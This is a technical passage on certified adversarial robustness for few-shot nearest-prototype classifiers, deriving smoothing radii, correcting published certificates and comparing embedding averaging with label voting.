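In the two-dimensional cat-and-dog task, suppose the noisy copies of the cat photograph at σ = 0.5 have the average embedding (0.70, 0.59). This point is 0.078 from the diagonal, the same margin as before smoothing. The radius is 0.078/1.60 = 0.049, compared with 0.0039 for the unsmoothed encoder that stretched distances by a factor of 20. The larger radius is still small in pixels, since a change of norm 0.049 spread evenly over an 84×84 colour image alters each value by less than a tenth of one step out of 255.

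As in ordinary smoothing, more noise doesn't always help, even though r is proportional to σ. As σ grows, the smoothed embeddings of all queries move closer together, which shrinks the margins.

The radius also applies only in the coordinates to which the noise is added. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) makes this point for sound, where adding noise to the waveform leads to different robustness claims than adding it to features computed from the waveform. For images, the usual problem is rescaling. If a program divides colour values by 0.25 before adding noise, a computed radius of 0.5 covers only changes of norm up to 0.125 on the original scale.

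In a one-shot task there is a hard ceiling. Every boundary passes through the origin, as it did for the encoder with L = 1, so the margin is again at most 1 and

r ≤ 1.25σ.

The same ceiling applies with more examples per class if the classifier rescales its prototypes to length one. Most queries will fall well below it. Even if every noisy copy of a query embeds exactly at the prototype of its class, the margin is only half the distance to the nearest other prototype. This gives r = 0.89σ for prototypes at right angles and 0.63σ for prototypes at 60 degrees.

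### A sharper bound from one dimension

The ceiling comes from the proof, not from the smoothed classifier. The Lipschitz argument assumes that the smoothed embedding changes at the maximum possible rate along the attacker's entire path, but an encoder can reach that rate only where its noisy embeddings cancel out. A query with a wide margin starts far from any such point.

*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) proves a lemma that accounts for this. Let h be any function of the input with values between 0 and 1, and let H(x) now be its average over the noise. Then Φ⁻¹(H(x)) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal distribution function from the standard smoothing theorem.

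The proof bounds how fast H can change at a point where its value is p. Among all functions h with noise average p, the one with the steepest average is a step function that equals 1 where the noise component along v exceeds a threshold and 0 elsewhere. Any other h has some weight where that component is smaller, and moving this weight to where the component is larger increases the slope without changing p. The step function's slope is φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where φ is the standard normal density. This is 0.40/σ at p = 0.5, 0.18/σ at p = 0.9 and 0.03/σ at p = 0.99. Applying Φ⁻¹ stretches the scale near 0 and 1 by exactly enough to make this limit constant, at 1/σ.

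To use the lemma on prototypes, reduce the embedding to one number for each rival k. Let u be the unit vector pointing from c_k to c_1. The query stays nearer to c_1 than to c_k as long as ⟨g, u⟩, the component of g along u, exceeds the boundary's position on the same axis,

b = (‖c_1‖² − ‖c_k‖²) / (2‖c_1 − c_k‖).

The difference ⟨g, u⟩ − b is the margin m_k. Since f and u both have length one, h = (1 + ⟨f, u⟩)/2 lies between 0 and 1, and its noise average is (1 + ⟨g, u⟩)/2. By the lemma, an attacker needs a change of norm at least

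r_k = σ · [Φ⁻¹((1 + ⟨g, u⟩)/2) − Φ⁻¹((1 + b)/2)]

to bring the query to the boundary with class k. The certified radius is the smallest r_k over all rivals. This general form is a derivation from the lemma rather than a quoted theorem. The case b = 0 appears in the speaker-recognition paper of Korzh and colleagues.

The new radius r_k is never smaller than the Lipschitz radius for the same rival. The slope of Φ⁻¹ is at least √(2π), its value at one half, and the two arguments of Φ⁻¹ in the formula differ by m_k/2. So r_k is at least σ√(2π) · m_k/2 = σ√(π/2) · m_k, which is the Lipschitz radius. For example, with b = 0, a margin of 0.8 and σ = 0.5, the new radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64, while the Lipschitz radius is 0.50.

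| Margin (b = 0) | Radius from m/L | Radius from the lemma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 | 0.25σ | 0.25σ |
| 0.50 | 0.63σ | 0.67σ |
| 0.80 | 1.00σ | 1.28σ |
| 0.95 | 1.19σ | 1.96σ |
| 0.99 | 1.24σ | 2.58σ |

So the ceiling of 1.25σ disappears, and the radius grows without limit as the margin approaches 1. But few queries will benefit that much. If a query's noisy copies all embed at its own prototype and the nearest other prototype is at a right angle, the radius rises by 19%, from 0.89σ to 1.05σ. If the other prototype is at 60 degrees, the radius rises by 8%. For the cat photograph, whose margin is 0.078, both methods give a radius of 0.049.

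When prototypes have unequal lengths, the nearest boundary may not determine the radius. Suppose g = (0.95, 0), with prototypes c_1 = (0.9, 0), c_2 = (0.5, 0) and c_3 = (0.81, −0.58). The boundary with c_2 is 0.25 from g, and the boundary with c_3 is 0.30 away. But g is near the edge of the unit circle and can move only slowly towards c_2 at first, so reaching that boundary takes an input change of at least 0.92σ. Reaching the boundary with c_3 may take only 0.38σ. A program therefore has to compute r_k for every rival, not just the one with the smallest margin.

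If we know only ⟨g, u⟩ about the noisy embeddings, r_k is the best possible radius against rival k. An encoder that outputs u on one side of a flat boundary and −u on the other attains this radius exactly. Knowing the whole vector g can give a larger radius. If the norm of g is close to 1, almost all the noisy embeddings lie close together, so the encoder cannot be switching between u and −u.

### The speaker-recognition theorem

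For speaker identification, Korzh and colleagues define

φ = 1/2 + ⟨g, c_1 − c_2⟩ / (2‖c_1 − c_2‖),

where c_2 is the second-nearest prototype, and their Theorem 1 certifies the label for every change of norm up to σΦ⁻¹(φ). This is r_k for a single rival, with b = 0.

The value b = 0 is correct in their setting because they give every prototype length one. It would be wrong for plain averages of several support embeddings, which prototypical networks normally use, because a class whose examples embed close together has a longer prototype than a scattered class. For example, prototypes of length 0.9 and 0.8 that lie 0.85 apart have b = 0.1. If ⟨g, u⟩ = 0.3 and σ = 0.5, the speaker formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the lemma supports only 0.13. If the rival class has the longer prototype, the formula gives a smaller radius than the lemma supports.

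The restriction to one rival does more damage. The theorem is about the nearest of all prototypes, but the proof in the preprint by Korzh and colleagues establishes only that c_1 stays nearer than c_2. With three speakers the theorem can fail. Let the prototypes be

c_1 = (0.6, 0, 0.8), c_2 = (0.3, 0.52, 0.8) and c_3 = (0.6, 0, −0.8),

and suppose that 60% of the noisy copies of a recording embed exactly at c_1 and the other 40% at c_3, with a flat boundary in input space between the two regions. The average embedding is (0.6, 0, 0.16). Its distances to the three prototypes are 0.64, 0.88 and 0.96, so speaker 2 comes second although not one noisy copy embeds there. The theorem certifies a radius of 0.39σ. But moving the recording 0.25σ towards the boundary makes the two regions equally likely, and a slightly larger change hands the recording to speaker 3.

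Pautov and colleagues' certificate fails on the same example even with the correct denominator, because it also uses only c_2 and gives a radius of 0.38σ. Taking the smallest r_k over both rivals gives a safe radius of 0.20σ.

Apart from this gap, the speaker theorem is the better of the two certificates, but probably not by much. When a query embeds near its own prototype, the advantage is roughly the 19% gain for prototypes at right angles, and noise reduces it further by shortening g. A small advantage fits the marginal improvement described in the 2025 conference paper better than the 2024 preprint's report that the new method significantly outperforms the old one.

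Korzh and colleagues add that their method cannot certify speaker verification, the task of accepting or rejecting one claimed identity, because the method needs two prototypes. The lemma does not need two. If a system accepts a recording when ⟨g, c⟩ exceeds a threshold t, where c is the claimed speaker's unit-length prototype, then setting u = c and b = t in the formula for r_k gives a radius within which the decision stays "accept". With ⟨g, c⟩ = 0.8 and t = 0.6, the radius is 0.44σ.

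### Staying close to the clean embedding

Xia and colleagues apply the same lemma with a different direction. Instead of the axis between two prototypes, they project the noisy embeddings on f(x), the embedding of the query without noise. Their Gaussian robustness score is

S = (1 + ⟨g(x), f(x)⟩)/2,

which is 1 when the noise leaves the embedding unchanged. Their Theorem 1 states that for every x′ within distance r of x, provided that r < σΦ⁻¹(S),

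cos(g(x′), f(x)) ≥ 2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − r/σ) − 1.

The method, called feature-space smoothing, adds noise to the image rather than to the features, then averages the resulting features. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* uses the same term for a claim about the feature space itself, so the two kinds of certificate are not comparable.

This theorem guarantees that the smoothed embedding under attack points in roughly the same direction as the clean one. It doesn't involve prototypes, so it may also be useful for tasks without classes. For example, the cosine between the two embeddings stays at or above 0.5 up to a radius of σ · (Φ⁻¹(S) − 0.67). This alone doesn't guarantee that the label stays the same. A cosine of 0.5 allows a turn of 60 degrees, but if two one-shot prototypes are at right angles, a query embedded at its own prototype can reach the boundary by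 turning only 45 degrees.

A second result supplies the missing geometry. If the clean embedding has margin m_k against rival k and the prototypes have length one, the closest direction on the boundary has cosine √(1 − m_k²) with f(x). The label is safe while the guaranteed cosine exceeds the largest of these values, which is the one for the smallest margin m. The radius is therefore

r = σ · [Φ⁻¹(S) − Φ⁻¹((1 + √(1 − m²))/2)].

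Xia and colleagues take the maximum over every competitor, so their certificate avoids the error of checking only the second-nearest prototype. They derive the formula for matching images to captions and also use it with trained class prototypes. An average of support embeddings works equally well once scaled to length one.

This radius and the smallest r_k certify the same classifier, and either can be larger. Suppose that noise only shortens the embedding, so that g points in the same direction as f(x), and that the clean margin is 0.5. At ‖g‖ = 0.80, the cosine method certifies nothing, while projecting on the axis between the prototypes gives a radius of 0.52σ. At ‖g‖ = 0.95, the cosine method gives 0.46σ and the projection 0.64σ. At ‖g‖ = 0.99, the cosine method gives 1.08σ and the projection 0.67σ. The crossover is near 0.97. The cosine method is therefore better for a very stable encoder,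 but the projection is better for a less stable one because it counts only movement towards a rival. Since both bounds are valid, a program could compute both and keep the larger.

Xia and colleagues also guarantee something different, that the smoothed classifier under attack returns the label the unsmoothed classifier gives to x. The other certificates compare the smoothed classifier only with itself. Tying the guarantee to f(x) makes it fragile in one respect, because attackers can easily move f(x). A tiny change to the image may swing f(x) away from g(x), which lowers S and can wipe out the certificate, although it can't produce a false one. The lemma permits any fixed unit vector, and projecting on g/‖g‖ instead would avoid this problem and give the highest score of any direction, (1 + ‖g‖)/2.

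Xia and colleagues add a denoiser and a correcting network to a frozen encoder to raise S. The denoiser is compatible with the proof because the lemma holds for any processing between the noisy image and the embedding. The correcting network, however, adds a vector to an embedding of length one, so the sum can have any length. The theorem applies only if the system scales the sum back to length one before averaging, and the printed formula for the combined encoder omits that step.

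### Center smoothing

All these bounds need embeddings of limited length. Kumar and Goldstein remove that condition by replacing the average with the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the noisy outputs. A few extreme outputs can shift an average a lot but hardly affect this centre. The method also works for outputs that aren't vectors, such as sets, if the distance between them satisfies the triangle inequality.

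To certify a change of norm r, the procedure finds a radius R at which the ball around the centre contains a share Φ(r/σ) of the noisy outputs, plus an allowance for sampling error. For r = 0.5σ, the share is 69%. By the smoothing theorem for ordinary classifiers, this ball still contains at least half of the noisy outputs after the attack. The smallest ball containing half of the attacked input's noisy outputs therefore overlaps it and is no larger, so the centre moves by at most 2R. The exact centre is hard to find for some distances, so the practical version uses the noisy output with the smallest median distance to the others, which raises the bound to 3R. A nearest-prototype label is safe if this bound is below the embedding margin of the centre.

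Center smoothing is usually a poor choice for unit-length embeddings. Suppose a query's smoothed embedding has length 0.9 and points at its own prototype, with the nearest rival prototype at a right angle. The noisy embeddings then lie about 0.44 from their average. In hundreds of dimensions those distances tend to be nearly equal, so R is about 0.44. The exact method then allows a movement of 0.87, which is more than the margin of 0.64, so it certifies nothing. The projection bound certifies a radius of 0.91σ for the same query. Center smoothing makes more sense for an encoder with unbounded outputs, or one that maps most noisy copies to nearly the same point and scatters the rest.

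## Estimating the certificate from noisy copies

A program cannot compute the smoothed embedding g(x) exactly for a deep network, so it estimates g(x) by running the encoder on n noisy copies of the query and averaging the outputs. The radii in the previous section are based on the exact g, so the procedure has to subtract an allowance for sampling error, and the certificate then holds only with a stated probability, usually about 99.9%. That probability is over the noise the program draws, not the attack. With a failure probability of 0.001 per query, the procedure may issue up to ten false certificates, on average, over 10,000 queries.

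### The two published algorithms

Algorithm 1 of Pautov and colleagues finds the nearest prototype. It draws n = 1,000 noisy copies and computes, for each prototype, an interval that should contain its distance from g. If one interval lies entirely below all the others, the algorithm returns that prototype's class. Otherwise it raises n by 1,000, draws a new batch of that size and tries again. If the intervals still overlap when n reaches 500,000, it abstains.

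Algorithm 2 runs Algorithm 1 on all the prototypes to find the nearest one, then again without it to find the second-nearest. It uses the averages from these runs to compute a lower confidence bound on the margin between the two. Dividing this bound by the Lipschitz constant L gives the radius.

The second search can fail even when the query's label is secure. If a query embeds very close to c_1 and equally far from c_2 and c_3, no number of noisy copies will show which of those two is second-nearest, so the search runs to its limit and the query gets no certificate. Identifying the second-nearest prototype isn't useful anyway, because it need not have the nearest boundary. Korzh and colleagues merge the two searches into one loop but still require the second-nearest prototype to be identified. With 1,118 speakers, near-ties for second place are probably common.

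### The mean distance is not the distance of the mean

Estimating the distance from g to a prototype by averaging the distances from the noisy copies can give the wrong label. Suppose half the noisy copies embed at (0.6, 0.8) and half at (0.6, −0.8), so that g = (0.6, 0). A prototype at (0.3, 0) is 0.30 from g, and one at (0.6, 0.8) is 0.80 from it. But the average distance from the copies is 0.85 to the first prototype and 0.80 to the second, so averaging selects the wrong one.

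Squared distances behave better. For unit-length embeddings, the average squared distance from the noisy copies to c_k is

‖g − c_k‖² + 1 − ‖g‖².

If the program averages the n copies before taking the squared distance, the expected excess falls from 1 − ‖g‖² to (1 − ‖g‖²)/n. For ‖g‖ = 0.9 and n = 1,000, the reduced excess is about 0.0002.

Pautov and colleagues remove the remaining bias by drawing two independent batches of n noisy copies, with averages ĝ and ĝ′, and computing the dot product (ĝ − c_k)·(ĝ′ − c_k). Because the batches are independent, the product's expected value is exactly ‖g − c_k‖². This requires twice as many noisy copies.

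To turn the estimate into an interval they use Hoeffding's inequality. If n independent numbers each lie in a range of width R, their average differs from its expected value by t or more with probability at most 2·exp(−2nt²/R²). Setting this equal to the allowed failure probability and solving for t gives the half-width of the interval. The dot product expands to

ĝ·ĝ′ − ĝ·c_k − ĝ′·c_k + ‖c_k‖²,

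and its first three terms are random, so each gets its own interval and a third of the allowed failure probability α.

At α = 0.001 and n = 1,000 per batch, the three half-widths add up to 0.40 with R = 2, which is a large enough R because each term lies between −1 and 1. Pautov and colleagues set R = 4, which doubles the total to 0.79. These intervals are wide for squared distances that can't exceed 4. For the cat photograph, the squared distances from the smoothed embedding to the two prototypes differ by 0.132, so the intervals stop overlapping only after about 72,000 noisy copies with R = 2, or 288,000 with R = 4.

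### A simpler estimate of the margin

The margin doesn't need the distances at all. It depends on the difference ‖g − c_k‖² − ‖g − c_1‖², in which the term ‖g‖² cancels. That leaves the linear expression from the previous section,

m_k = g·u_k − b_k,

where u_k is the unit vector pointing from c_k to c_1 and b_k is the position of the boundary along it. Both are known exactly once the support set is fixed. Each noisy copy therefore contributes a single number between −1 and 1, f(x + ε)·u_k, and the average of these numbers estimates g·u_k without bias. There is no need for a second batch.

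The formula in Algorithm 2 is already linear in this sense, because it subtracts one squared distance from another. Korzh and colleagues explicitly write the last step of their method as an average of one bounded number per copy. But both papers still use distance intervals to find the nearest prototypes. The linear form would also work for this, since c_1 is nearest exactly when every m_k is positive. Most of the width of the distance intervals is irrelevant to this comparison. For example, the term ĝ·ĝ′ is the same for every prototype, so it cannot affect their order.

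A complete procedure could use a small separate batch to guess which prototype is nearest, then draw n fresh copies and average f(x + ε)·u_k for each of the N − 1 rivals. Hoeffding's inequality, applied in one direction only and with α shared among the rivals, gives the allowance

t = √(2·ln((N − 1)/α) / n).

Subtracting t and b_k from each average gives a lower bound on each m_k. The smallest of these bounds is the certified margin, and the procedure abstains if it is negative. If the initial guess is wrong, the true margin against the real nearest prototype is negative, so a false certificate would require that bound to fail, which is very unlikely.

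For five classes, α = 0.001 and n = 1,000, t is 0.129. At σ = 1 this takes 0.16 off the radius.

| Noisy copies n | Allowance in margin | Allowance in radius (σ = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.129 | 0.161 |
| 10,000 | 0.041 | 0.051 |
| 100,000 | 0.013 | 0.016 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.004 | 0.005 |

Halving the allowance takes four times as many copies. The allowance does not depend on the dimension of the embedding or the distance between the prototypes, and it depends little on the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, it is 0.17 at n = 1,000. In the distance method, an error in the squared distances is divided by the distance between the prototypes to give the error in the margin, so the method is least accurate for similar classes.

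The effect of the allowance depends on the query. If every noisy copy embeds at its own class's prototype and the nearest rival prototype is at a right angle to it, the exact radius is 0.89σ, and estimating it from 1,000 copies reduces the certified radius by 18%. For the cat photograph, which has a margin of 0.078 and a single rival, 1,000 copies are too few to certify any radius. Getting a positive bound takes about 2,300 copies, and certifying half the true margin takes about 9,100.

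Sampling also reintroduces an upper limit on the sharper radius from the one-dimensional lemma. Even if f(x + ε)·u_k equals 1 for all 1,000 copies, the lower bound is 0.871, which gives a radius of 1.52σ when b_k = 0. With 100,000 copies, the limit is 2.49σ.

### When the copies agree

Hoeffding's inequality is pessimistic because, as *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) explains, it assumes the largest variance the range allows. Here, that means half the noisy copies are at −1 and half at 1. For most queries worth certifying, the noisy copies embed near one another, so the variance is much smaller.

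An empirical Bernstein bound instead estimates the variance from the samples. If f(x + ε)·u_k has a standard deviation of 0.2, this bound cuts the allowance from 0.129 to about 0.07 at n = 1,000, and from 0.041 to 0.013 at n = 10,000. In *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing*, Liang (2025) proposes bounds of this kind for smoothed classifiers that average class scores. These bounds should work equally well for prototypes, since the proof requires only independent numbers in a known range.

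### Repeated looks

Both published algorithms keep adding samples until the intervals separate. Pautov and colleagues give the failure probability as Nα for the search and α + Nα − Nα² for the whole procedure. The latter is about 0.006 for five classes at α = 0.001. This calculation omits the second search in Algorithm 2. It also doesn't account for repeated checks of the data, which can happen 500 times between n = 1,000 and the limit.

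Each look is another chance for an interval to miss the true distance. If each look had a 0.1% chance of a misleading result and the looks were independent, 500 of them would have a 39% chance of producing at least one. Later looks can't correct such a result, because the algorithm stops as soon as the intervals separate. The queries that go through many looks are also the near-ties, where a small sampling error is enough to make the algorithm pick the wrong class. Pooling all the samples doesn't solve the problem, because a running average that continues forever will eventually move more than any fixed number of standard errors from the true value. A program that checks indefinitely at a fixed confidence level is therefore certain to get a misleading interval at some point.

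Pautov and colleagues' reported results are probably safe from this, but by accident. Setting R = 4 where 2 is enough makes each interval twice as wide as necessary, which raises the exponential in Hoeffding's bound to the fourth power. The actual failure probability per term is at most about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ instead of 0.00033, easily small enough to cover 500 looks. A proper accounting would give the same safety with far fewer copies.

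The speaker-recognition method has a bigger problem, because the error probability that Korzh and colleagues state, 1 − (1 − α)^(N+1), is 67% at their default settings of N = 1,118 and α = 0.001. This formula again leaves out the number of looks. It also treats the intervals as independent, although they all use the same noise. Without that assumption, the bound is 1,119 × 0.001, which is above 1 and so guarantees nothing. The true error rate must be far lower, since Hoeffding intervals seldom fail as often as their bound allows, but the method doesn't prove this at its default settings. Dividing α by 1,119 would correct for the number of speakers and widen the distance intervals by only about a third.

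### Confidence sequences

Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, examines the same difficulty for ordinary smoothed classifiers. The standard practice is to draw 100,000 noisy copies and compute one confidence interval, even though ten copies might have been enough to show that a query can't be certified. If 100,000 are too few, the procedure can't simply draw more and test again, because the first interval has used all of the allowed failure probability.

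A confidence sequence solves this by giving an interval after every sample. With probability at least 1 − α, all of these intervals contain the true value. The program can therefore check the interval after any sample and stop for any reason without weakening this guarantee.

The simplest construction divides α among the looks. Voráček looks only when the number of noisy copies is a power of two, 2^k, and allows that look a failure probability of α/(k(k + 1)). These shares sum to at most α, however many looks there are. Each look can reuse all the earlier copies, because the sum of the shares bounds the total failure probability even if the looks are dependent.

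Voráček's theorem is about yes-or-no votes, but the same division of α works with Hoeffding intervals for the margin. Suppose a program looks at 1,000 copies, then 2,000, then 4,000 and so on, and the looks receive shares α/2, α/6, α/12, etc. Compared with a single planned look at the same n, the allowance is 4% wider at n = 1,000 and 25% wider at the tenth look, when n = 512,000. Even dividing α equally among 500 looks would widen it by only 32%. The flaw in the published stopping rules can therefore be repaired with a modest increase in the allowance.

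In *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) construct confidence sequences that also adapt to the variance. For each candidate value of the mean, the program plays an imaginary game, starting with one unit of money and betting on each new number at odds that would be fair if the candidate were the true mean. If the odds are fair, the chance of reaching 1,000 units is at most 1 in 1,000, however long the game lasts. The program therefore discards every candidate whose game reaches 1,000 units and keeps the rest as the confidence set. In their simulations, this method easily beat both Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein intervals. It works for any numbers in a known range, including f(x + ε)·u_k, which can be rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

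Stopping early saves the most copies when the attack limit is fixed in advance. The program then only has to decide whether the radius exceeds that limit, and can stop as soon as the interval lies entirely on one side of it. Certifying a radius of 0.5 at σ = 1 requires a margin of 0.399. With five classes and Hoeffding intervals, a query with a true margin of 0.70 typically needs about 180 copies, and one with a margin of 0.42 needs about 37,000. These counts exclude any extra copies needed to account for checking the interval repeatedly.

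Voráček measured how many copies per image label voting needs on CIFAR-10. At radius 0.5, the betting method needed 531 on average and the division at powers of two needed 635. An earlier adaptive scheme by Horváth and colleagues, which divides α equally among four planned sample sizes, needed 1,976. At radius 2, the averages were 2,130, 2,670 and 4,623, respectively. All are far below the customary 100,000. The reduction would be smaller if the goal were to certify the largest possible radius, because every further copy would then tighten the bound a little.

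### Abstentions and time per image

Pautov and colleagues had Algorithm 1 abstain if it failed to identify the nearest prototype with up to 500,000 copies of an image. Across their three datasets, the abstention rate was 1.6% to 2.4% with one example per class and 1.2% to 3.8% with five. Reducing α from 0.01 to 0.0001 raised the rate by at most 0.8 percentage points. That fits the theory, because the same reduction widens Hoeffding intervals by only 31%. Most images needed fewer than 10,000 copies.

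An abstention counts against certified accuracy, but a classifier may still abstain when a certified image is attacked. The certificate guarantees that the exact smoothed embedding of the altered image stays nearest to c_1, though the margin may be very small. A deployed classifier estimates that embedding from noisy copies of the altered image, and it will probably abstain if the margin is very small. An attacker who stays within the certified radius may therefore be able to prevent an answer, but will very rarely cause a wrong one.

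On a V100 graphics processor, Algorithm 2 took an average of 0.044 seconds per bird image with n = 1,000, 0.51 seconds with n = 10,000 and 4.7 seconds with n = 100,000. The encoder was a small network with four convolutional blocks. Times varied widely between images, with a standard deviation of 0.030 seconds at n = 1,000. Pautov and colleagues attribute this to differences in the number of rounds needed.

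These averages probably leave out the abstentions or come from runs with a lower limit. At the same speed, n = 500,000 would take about 24 seconds. If 1.6% of the images had run that long, they alone would have raised the average to almost 0.4 seconds. The loop as printed would be even slower, because it draws a fresh batch in every round. Going from 1,000 to 500,000 in steps of 1,000 would take 125 million noisy copies for one search, and twice that with the paired batches. A program that pools its copies and uses the linear estimate would reach the same limit with 500,000 copies.

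## Smoothing the label instead of the embedding

Once a program has embedded n noisy copies of a query, it can give each copy the label of its nearest prototype and return the most common label, instead of averaging the embeddings. This method, label voting, is ordinary randomised smoothing applied to a nearest-prototype classifier. Two papers wrongly argue that ordinary smoothing does not suit such classifiers because it relies on class probabilities. This mistake matters in practice because voting certifies a much larger radius than averaging for many queries.

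### The objection about class probabilities

Pautov and colleagues write that the proof behind ordinary smoothing "heavily exploits" the fact that a classifier maps each input to a fixed number of class probabilities. A few-shot encoder outputs a vector instead, and the classes change from task to task. They therefore say it is challenging to apply ordinary smoothing directly to few-shot classifiers, and they build their certificate in embedding space.

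Chandrasekaran, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness*, had already reached a similar conclusion about speaker identification. The usual system embeds a recording, compares it with the embeddings of known speakers and returns the closest speaker's label. They judged this design "not conducive" to smoothing certificates because it returns a label without a probability estimate. They replaced it with a conventional network that scores every speaker on a fixed list, and certified that network instead. This made the system less flexible, because adding a speaker means retraining at least the network's last layer.

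Both objections confuse two probabilities, the score a network gives a class for a single input and the share of noisy copies of that input that receive a given label. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues uses only the second. It holds for any base classifier, deterministic or random, so the classifier only has to output a label. In their own background section, Chandrasekaran and colleagues also describe the method as transforming any classifier and using random sampling to estimate the probability of each class's decision region under the noise.

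The changing classes don't prevent certification either, because once the support set is fixed, the prototypes are constants and the nearest-prototype rule is an ordinary function from images to N labels. A new task defines a new function with its own certificates. Certificates from earlier tasks don't have to carry over, because each one applies to a single query and a single classifier.

Pautov and colleagues describe a variant of smoothing that averages vectors of class scores. A raw embedding is not such a vector, but a prototypical network also produces class scores. Snell and colleagues trained theirs with class probabilities proportional to exp(−‖f(x) − c_k‖²), and a smoothed classifier could average these over the noise. In a one-shot task with two prototypes at right angles, if every noisy copy embeds at the correct prototype, the average score for that class is 0.88. The one-dimensional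 lemma behind the sharper embedding bound then gives a radius of 1.18σ, compared with 1.05σ for the averaged embedding.

### What voting does not require

Label voting works with embeddings of any length, so it applies to the original prototypical network, which the embedding theorem does not cover. It also works with any distance and with few-shot methods that have no prototypes. Pautov and colleagues say their approach transfers easily to matching networks, which weight the support labels by similarity to the query. For MAML, which adapts the network's own weights to the support set, they say the certificates would still have to be derived. Voting needs no new derivation for either method, because both are fixed functions from query to label once they have processed the support set.

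Voting also avoids the error of checking only the second-nearest prototype. If one label gets more than half of the noisy copies, no other label can beat it, however many classes there are. In the earlier three-speaker example, where speaker 1 gets 60% of the noisy copies, the published certificates were too large and the repaired one gave 0.20σ. Voting gives σ·Φ⁻¹(0.6) = 0.25σ, exactly the distance the recording must move before speaker 3 ties with speaker 1.

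### Binomial intervals

*Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) summarises the sampling procedure of Cohen and colleagues, which applies unchanged to prototypes. The procedure classifies a first batch of noisy copies and takes the most common label, A, as the likely winner. It then classifies a second, independent batch of n copies and counts the k votes for A. The batches must be separate because when a label is chosen for its high count in one batch, that count tends to overstate the label's true probability.

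From k and n, the program computes the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on p, the true probability that a noisy input is labelled A. This bound is the value of p at which a count of k or more would have probability exactly α. If the bound exceeds one half, the certified radius is σ·Φ⁻¹ of the bound. Otherwise the program abstains.

When the vote is unanimous, the probability of n votes out of n is pⁿ, so the lower bound on p is α^(1/n). With n = 1,000 and α = 0.001, the bound is 0.9931 and the radius is 2.46σ. With n = 100,000 and the same α, the radius is 3.81σ.

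| Votes for A out of 1,000 | Radius if the share were exact | Certified radius (α = 0.001) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 600 | 0.25σ | 0.13σ |
| 700 | 0.52σ | 0.39σ |
| 900 | 1.28σ | 1.11σ |
| 990 | 2.33σ | 1.98σ |
| 1,000 | unlimited | 2.46σ |

Certification requires at least 550 of the 1,000 votes to go to one class. The binomial bound is tightest when the copies agree, and Hoeffding's inequality is much looser in that case. For the same unanimous vote, it would give a radius of about 1.6σ.

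With many classes, the majority requirement can prevent certification even when the top class is far ahead of the others. Korzh and colleagues impose it in their own test of ordinary smoothing, where the correct speaker has to win more than half of the copies. Suppose a speaker wins 45% and no other speaker wins more than 5%. The majority test certifies nothing, but the general form of the theorem, which also uses the runner-up's share, gives a radius of 0.76σ. With 1,000 copies and separate upper bounds for all 1,117 rivals, the certified radius is about 0.5σ. So a few-shot system with many classes should bound the rivals' shares as well.

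### Three queries compared

Suppose classes A and B have prototypes of equal length. Let u be the unit vector pointing from B's prototype to A's, and let s be the projection of a noisy copy's embedding onto u. Then s lies between −1 and 1, and the copy is nearer to A when s is positive. Voting uses only the sign of s, whereas embedding smoothing uses the mean of s, for which the sharper bound gives a radius of σ·Φ⁻¹((1 + |mean|)/2).

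Both radii come from the same lemma. Cohen and colleagues note in a footnote that the lemma implies their theorem when applied to the function that equals 1 where the classifier returns a given label and 0 elsewhere. The radius for embedding smoothing comes from applying the lemma to (1 + s)/2 instead.

For one query, 60% of the noisy copies have s = 0.1 and 40% have s = −0.5. A wins the vote, but the mean of s is 0.06 − 0.20 = −0.14, so the averaged embedding is nearer to B.

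(b) For a second query, every copy has s = 0.1. Both methods pick A. The vote is unanimous, but the mean is only 0.1.

(c) In a third case, 70% of the copies have s = 1 and 30% have s = −0.1. Both methods pick A again, with a mean of 0.67 but a vote share of only 0.70.

| Query | Vote, exact share | Vote, 1,000 copies | Embedding, exact mean | Embedding, 1,000 copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
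| (a) | A, 0.25σ | A, 0.13σ | B, 0.18σ | B, 0.03σ |
| (b) | A, unlimited | A, 2.46σ | A, 0.13σ | abstains |
| (c) | A, 0.52σ | A, 0.39σ | A, 0.97σ | A, 0.76σ |

The last column uses the one-sided Hoeffding allowance of 0.118. This exceeds the mean in (b), so the embedding method certifies nothing from 1,000 copies. An empirical Bernstein bound, which is tighter when the copies agree, would certify about 0.08σ.

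In (a) the two methods certify opposite labels for the same image. Both certificates are correct because they are proofs about different classifiers, one that votes and one that averages. Neither the certificate nor the clean accuracy of one classifier applies to the other.

The gap in (b) is partly an artefact of the proof. The bound has to allow for an encoder that puts 55% of the noise at s = 1 and 45% at s = −1, with a flat boundary 0.13σ away, because this would also give a mean of 0.1. But no sample landed below 0.1, which rules this encoder out. We can use that information without changing the classifier. Since all 1,000 copies landed at s = 0.1, at least 99.31% of the noise lies there or higher. The mean can't become negative until more than 1/11 of the noise has fallen to −1, and by the smoothing theorem that requires a change of at least (2.46 − 1.34)σ, or about 1.13σ. So the averaging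 classifier is far more robust on this query than its standard certificate indicates, though the voting classifier still has the larger proven radius.

### When each method gives the larger radius

Neither method always gives the larger radius, but queries like (b) are probably much more common than queries like (c). A noisy copy on A's side adds 1 to the vote's tally but only s to the embedding's, so averaging loses 1 − s relative to voting. A copy on B's side subtracts 1 from the vote's tally but only |s| from the embedding's, so averaging gains 1 − |s|. When both methods pick A, averaging therefore gives the larger radius exactly when the total gains on B's side exceed the total losses on A's side. In (c) the losses are zero and the gains are 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, which is the difference between the mean of 0.67 and the vote's tally of 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40.

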